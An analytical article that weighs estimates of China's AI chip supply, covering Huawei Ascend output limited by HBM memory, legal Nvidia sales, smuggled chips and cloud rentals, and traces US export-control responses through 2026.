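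### When the stockpile runs out

The September report forecast that the memory maker CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. The firm estimated that this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which use eight stacks each. It thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited. It concluded that export controls "have been effective" and that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

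As further evidence, Patel and colleagues noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This is suggestive, but Beijing may have asked for what it thought Washington would grant.

The finding doesn't fit very well with Patel's jigsaw analogy, in which China can easily replace one missing piece. HBM was one piece, yet within a year his firm considered it the main limit on China's AI chip industry. Patel could reply that the limit will not last, since his firm thought it "inevitable" that CXMT would convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. The firm wanted BIS to put CXMT on the Entity List before that happened.

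Huawei also found a way to use less HBM. The Ascend 950PR, which it began mass-producing in early 2026, probably uses slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in quantity, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei therefore designed it for "prefill", the stage in which an AI model processes a prompt, and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the reply. Patel and colleagues had mentioned slower memory in September but considered it unsuitable for serving leading models at scale. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report cited by Epoch AI.

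Epoch AI's median estimate for all Ascends in 2026 is 1.5 million:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 910C row depends on how much of the stockpile was left. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and used about 7.6 million of them in late 2024 and 2025, after allowing for packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, but it calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative".

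If these figures are roughly correct, Chinese HBM supports about 240,000 chips in 2026, just under the 250,000 to 300,000 in Patel and colleagues' narrowest prediction. However, Epoch AI took its estimates of CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, and the 950DT is a different chip from the 910C, so this doesn't independently confirm the prediction. Their broader prediction looks wrong, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double from about 800,000 in 2025, and it would still rise substantially without smuggled memory.

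To reach that total, SMIC would have to make over 2.1 million dies for the 950PRs and 950DTs, since each contains two. That is far more than the 800,000 to 850,000 locally made dies JP Morgan forecast for Huawei in 2026, but JP Morgan was counting dies of about 700 square millimetres, and those in the 950 are about 400. If a process has a 20% yield on dies the size of the 910C's, the formula for random defects gives about 38% for the 950's. A wafer also holds about 140 of the smaller dies, compared with 80 of the larger ones. Together these differences would more than triple the number of good dies per wafer, so SMIC could meet the target with about 3,300 wafers a month.

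The newest reports describe a shortage but give no production figure. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that limited capacity was keeping Huawei from meeting demand, and that it had raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supply. DeepSeek alone planned to deploy at least 160,000 of these chips, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei admitted at its annual conference that supply could not keep up.

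A few weeks later ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claimed Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China. That could be true whether Huawei's output is high or low, because US and Chinese restrictions have both reduced Nvidia's sales there. The shortage fits Patel's view of the memory problem, but demand has grown so quickly that Huawei could double its output and still run short.

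### Huawei against Nvidia

Even 1.5 million Ascends would provide little computing power compared with Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that they would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. In testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or about 1% to 2% of US production. The two estimates use different units and comparison groups, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

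These figures also rely on specifications, which probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100 on paper, but DeepSeek researchers put its performance at 60% of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI also thinks the gap is wider in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on this measure, although it had to assume a price for Huawei's chip.

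McGuire estimated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. He assumed that Nvidia would make 7 to 8 million chips, each 26 times as powerful as Huawei's best. At a 30% yield and with a quarter of the chips lost in packaging, Huawei would need about 11 million wafers. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's total advanced capacity in 2027 would be less than a million wafers a year. McGuire's calculation works only if each chip contains one large die, which is generous to Huawei. It is a good argument against the view that China is about to match Nvidia, but Patel and colleagues had already written that the United States was far ahead.

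The White House seems to have been working from a much higher number than Kessler's. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China quoted press reports that officials deciding whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China had seen estimates that Huawei's 910C capacity would reach "a few million" in 2026, and had been impressed by the CloudMatrix 384. McGuire had warned that autumn that a policy of letting American companies sell chips only slightly better than China's best gave those companies a reason to exaggerate what Huawei could do. Even 3 million 910Cs would be worth only about 2.4 million H100s on paper, or a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia.

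Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as CXMT expands. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. The performance of Huawei's chips would then increasingly limit the company. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain on 5–7 nm processes until at least 2030 because it cannot buy better lithography machines.

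## How much foreign computing power still reaches China

Huawei's shortage matters less to a Chinese AI company that can use Nvidia's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies own or rent computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, only about a third of it from Chinese-designed chips. In 2023 Patel expected the revised controls to stop Nvidia from making a useful chip for China and to keep smuggling fairly small, but he was at least partly wrong about both. By January 2025 he was also warning about chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

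### Chips that Nvidia could sell legally

In the October 2023 transcript from Pagoda Capital News, Patel said it would be "very difficult for anyone to make 'the China version' of a chip", and that any such version would perform far worse than chips sold elsewhere. O'Laughlin agreed and called the restriction on memory bandwidth "the killer". But the rule limited computing speed, not memory bandwidth, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within that limit. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 had about 15% of the H200's computing speed. But it had unusually high memory bandwidth, which made it good at inference, the work of running a trained model.

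Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington banned the chip in April 2025. Those chips amount to 224,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values them at almost $18 billion, so buyers paid about $12,000 a chip, or $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Heim told ChinaTalk that a data-centre AI chip cost about $30,000. Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, which must explain some of the premium, but they were probably also paying for the H20's memory.

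Patel was right about training and wrong about inference. He rejected the idea that worse chips would do for inference, because OpenAI ran GPT-4 on about 96 H100s at a time. The H20 was much worse than the H100 at arithmetic, but its memory was no worse. The H20 and AMD's similar MI308X supplied China with about 245,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the foreign computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has bought legally since 2020. China bought these chips after the rule that Patel called "near perfect".

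ChinaTalk estimates legal purchases at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the firmest estimate in this section because it relies mainly on Epoch AI's sales data and companies' financial filings. Most of the uncertainty comes from A100s, which Nvidia sold worldwide before October 2022 without a separate Chinese model.

The United States lifted its H20 ban in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip. The same thing happened on a larger scale after President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. The H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so a million of them would have roughly tripled China's legal total. They would have helped most with training, for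 which the Council on Foreign Relations considered the H200 far better than any other chip available in China.

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). A month later, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Their US licences allowed up to 100,000 each, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

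On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had argued in April that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips. Kessler was right that the shipments were small, since 20,000 H200s would add only about 4% to the legal total. But BIS deserves little credit for that, because it had licensed far more than China would accept.

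### Smuggled chips

Patel did not think the October 2023 rule would stop smuggling. He said chips were small and some would certainly get into China, but Chinese buyers wouldn't be able to get "billions of dollars worth every quarter". Schneider also doubted that smuggling would reach that scale.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached this figure by combining two estimates of the same trade. One starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, which total about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales the result up to include undetected smuggling.

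The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators have detected. If 140,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, and investigators have found a quarter of the trade, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the total is 560,000. The total is 1.4 million if they have found 10%, and 175,000 if they have found 80%. Epoch AI based its central assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be weak evidence about how much chip smuggling is detected.

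The other estimate is based on sales inside China. Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers were active in 2024 and that each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then allowed for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on diversion. The overlap between the two ranges is only somewhat reassuring, because both are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

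Other published figures are lower, but they aren't independent of one another. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI used much of the think tank's method for its own resale estimate. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of a single prosecution, over servers made by the American company Supermicro.

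#### Was it billions of dollars a quarter?

At $30,000 each, Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost $2.2 billion a quarter over the nine quarters from October 2023 to the end of 2025. This is a rough check on Patel's prediction, because Epoch AI's model covers only the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, and an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, not a chip. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s but does not cost 2.5 times as much. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, which assume that half the chips were B200s, work out at about $31,000 a chip.

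It is better to use Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips:

| Year | Chips smuggled (90% interval) | Value per quarter at $30,000 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | $1.3 billion ($0.5–3.3 billion) |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | $2.1 billion ($0.8–5.6 billion) |

These are manufacturers' prices, and Epoch AI says Chinese buyers may have paid one and a half to two times as much. Patel's prediction was therefore doubtful for 2024 and probably wrong for 2025, although he would still be right at the bottom of the range. The Financial Times found that smugglers had sold more than $1 billion of chips in about three months of 2025, while the H20 ban was in force, counting only the sales its reporters could trace.

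#### The main cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the larger, the Justice Department has charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through another company. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but it also alleges that most of the servers that company ordered went there. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of them did.

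The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to the Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites. The missing 50,000 would amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed remains under investigation, and the missing chips may not be in China, so Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero. The evidence is firmer in smaller cases, such as Hao Global's, where a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

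US officials say they acted on Megaspeed early. In a joint statement reported by ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

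Nvidia inspected some customers, but the inspections are weak evidence of where the chips went afterwards. Goodrich told ChinaTalk in January 2025 that, according to press reports, Nvidia had inspected some data centres only once and the chips had then disappeared.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can legally rent chips instead of smuggling them. Schneider said in October 2023 that nothing in the new rules would stop Tencent from training a model on Amazon's cloud. In the January 2025 episode, Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He also said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity "over the last few years", about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said that some of it belonged to American companies that were probably serving ByteDance, and that much of the rest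 was for ByteDance directly or for other Chinese companies.

Patel did not make clear how much of this capacity Malaysia had already built. If a data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and other equipment, three gigawatts would run more than two million H100s. That is twice ChinaTalk's later estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies rent anywhere. Much of the three gigawatts was therefore probably still planned, or served other customers and ordinary computing. Patel's warning about Malaysia was sound, but the three-gigawatt figure does not measure Chinese access to AI chips.

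Chris Miller asked what share of the chips going to countries like Malaysia was being diverted, and suggested it could be 20% or 80%. Goodrich replied that "no one really knows", because only the companies selling chips and servers could see the numbers. Heim pointed out that the diffusion rule would not stop Chinese companies from using chips in Malaysia remotely, but he thought it would still help because approved data-centre operators would have to check their customers.

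#### Can Washington cut off access?

Heim also saw an advantage in renting, because a cloud company can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. This is the kill-switch argument from the November 2026 episode. By then Patel opposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services, though less than two years earlier he had called the Malaysian build-out a "significant red flag". The two views are compatible if his worry was about who controls the data centres, but he has become more relaxed about renting.

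Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives further arguments for leaving access open. American intelligence agencies may learn something from Chinese companies' use of US clouds, and Washington can cut them off only once, so it might want to save that threat for a more dangerous moment. Beijing might also retaliate against restrictions by limiting rare earth exports again. But Tan notes that renting makes Beijing less dependent on buying American chips, which gives Washington less leverage when it offers to license them.

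The cut-off argument also has a timing problem. Turning off a data centre stops the next training run, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and copied. The threat is useful only if Washington can identify the important model and act before it is finished.

#### How much do they rent?

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of US computing power. The upper bound, unlike the lower one, counts everything available for anyone to rent, so Chinese companies could have reached it only by displacing all other customers. To calculate it, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies had sold since 2022. She removed sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. She then subtracted the computing power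 reserved for leading US labs and made further deductions for smaller buyers, which left about 9 million.

The lower bound is the total from deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thought the true figure was probably close to it, if the reports were accurate. ChinaTalk estimated about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, by simulating the possible size of known projects and adding an allowance for unknown ones. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

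Tan reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. The contract provides nearly twice the computing power of all the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August 2026.

Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Tan says Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that this would work because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the customer's distance from the chips matters much less than delays between the chips in a cluster, which slow down training.

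#### Washington's response in 2026

For most of 2026, the official position was that renting was legal. That began to change after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on benchmarks. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia hardware illegally and of accessing more of it remotely through Thailand. Within days, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips and those with black markets for chips. Commerce had earlier shelved a draft rule restricting sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

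Nvidia opposed further limits, saying export controls had already made it forfeit China and warning that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule BIS issued in November would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to Technopolis News, although Kress said demand elsewhere would make up for the loss.

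BIS (2026) said when it announced that rule that it should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. BIS also said, unusually, that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Lawyers had doubted that BIS could regulate cloud services, since its powers concern goods. The rule mostly avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips instead of the rental. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting one system between sites.

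It probably doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because a sale from one American company to another is not an export. Tan had warned that blocking only rentals abroad would encourage Chinese firms to rent in America. The Remote Access Security Act would cover rentals in both places, but it has passed only the House, not the Senate.

### Adding up China's computing power

ChinaTalk's count, apparently from early 2026, gives the most complete breakdown. The percentages in the table are calculated from its figures.

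| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented outside China | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

ChinaTalk says China's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about an eighth of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 20 million, but it is 14%. Without the rented chips, China's share would be about 9%. Even the row for Chinese-designed chips includes a lot of foreign manufacturing. Huawei's Ascends account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in that row, and TSMC could have made the processor dies for all of those Ascends.

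Some chips may appear in this table twice. Alibaba has access to Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, according to The Next Web. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips are still in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies are renting them, they could count as both smuggled and rented. Any H200s that Chinese companies buy under licence but keep abroad could also be counted twice in future. Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents should replace ChinaTalk's 452,000, not be added to it, which would bring the total to about 3 million.

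In the second of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* articles, Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating demand, and also arrived at 2.8 million. He estimated that China's AI services keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. He assumed that installed inference chips are busy 55% of the time and added 128,000 for training, which gave about 558,000. He then divided this by 20%, his estimate of the share of all Chinese-owned chips in use at a given time.

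The match is less impressive than it looks, because Corvino seems to have allowed for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. If only 20% of the fleet is active, the calculation should start from the active chips, about 271,000 with training averaged over the year. That gives a fleet of about 1.4 million, half his published figure. His own range for the share in use, 10% to 30%, gives a fleet of between 0.9 million and 2.7 million.

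The table's figures are also totals built up over several years, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's forecasts of what Huawei and Nvidia will make in 2026. Nvidia's 2026 output alone should exceed the entire world total that ChinaTalk used, so China's share at the end of that year will depend mostly on who gets the new chips, including the ones in data centres that now need a licence to serve Chinese customers.
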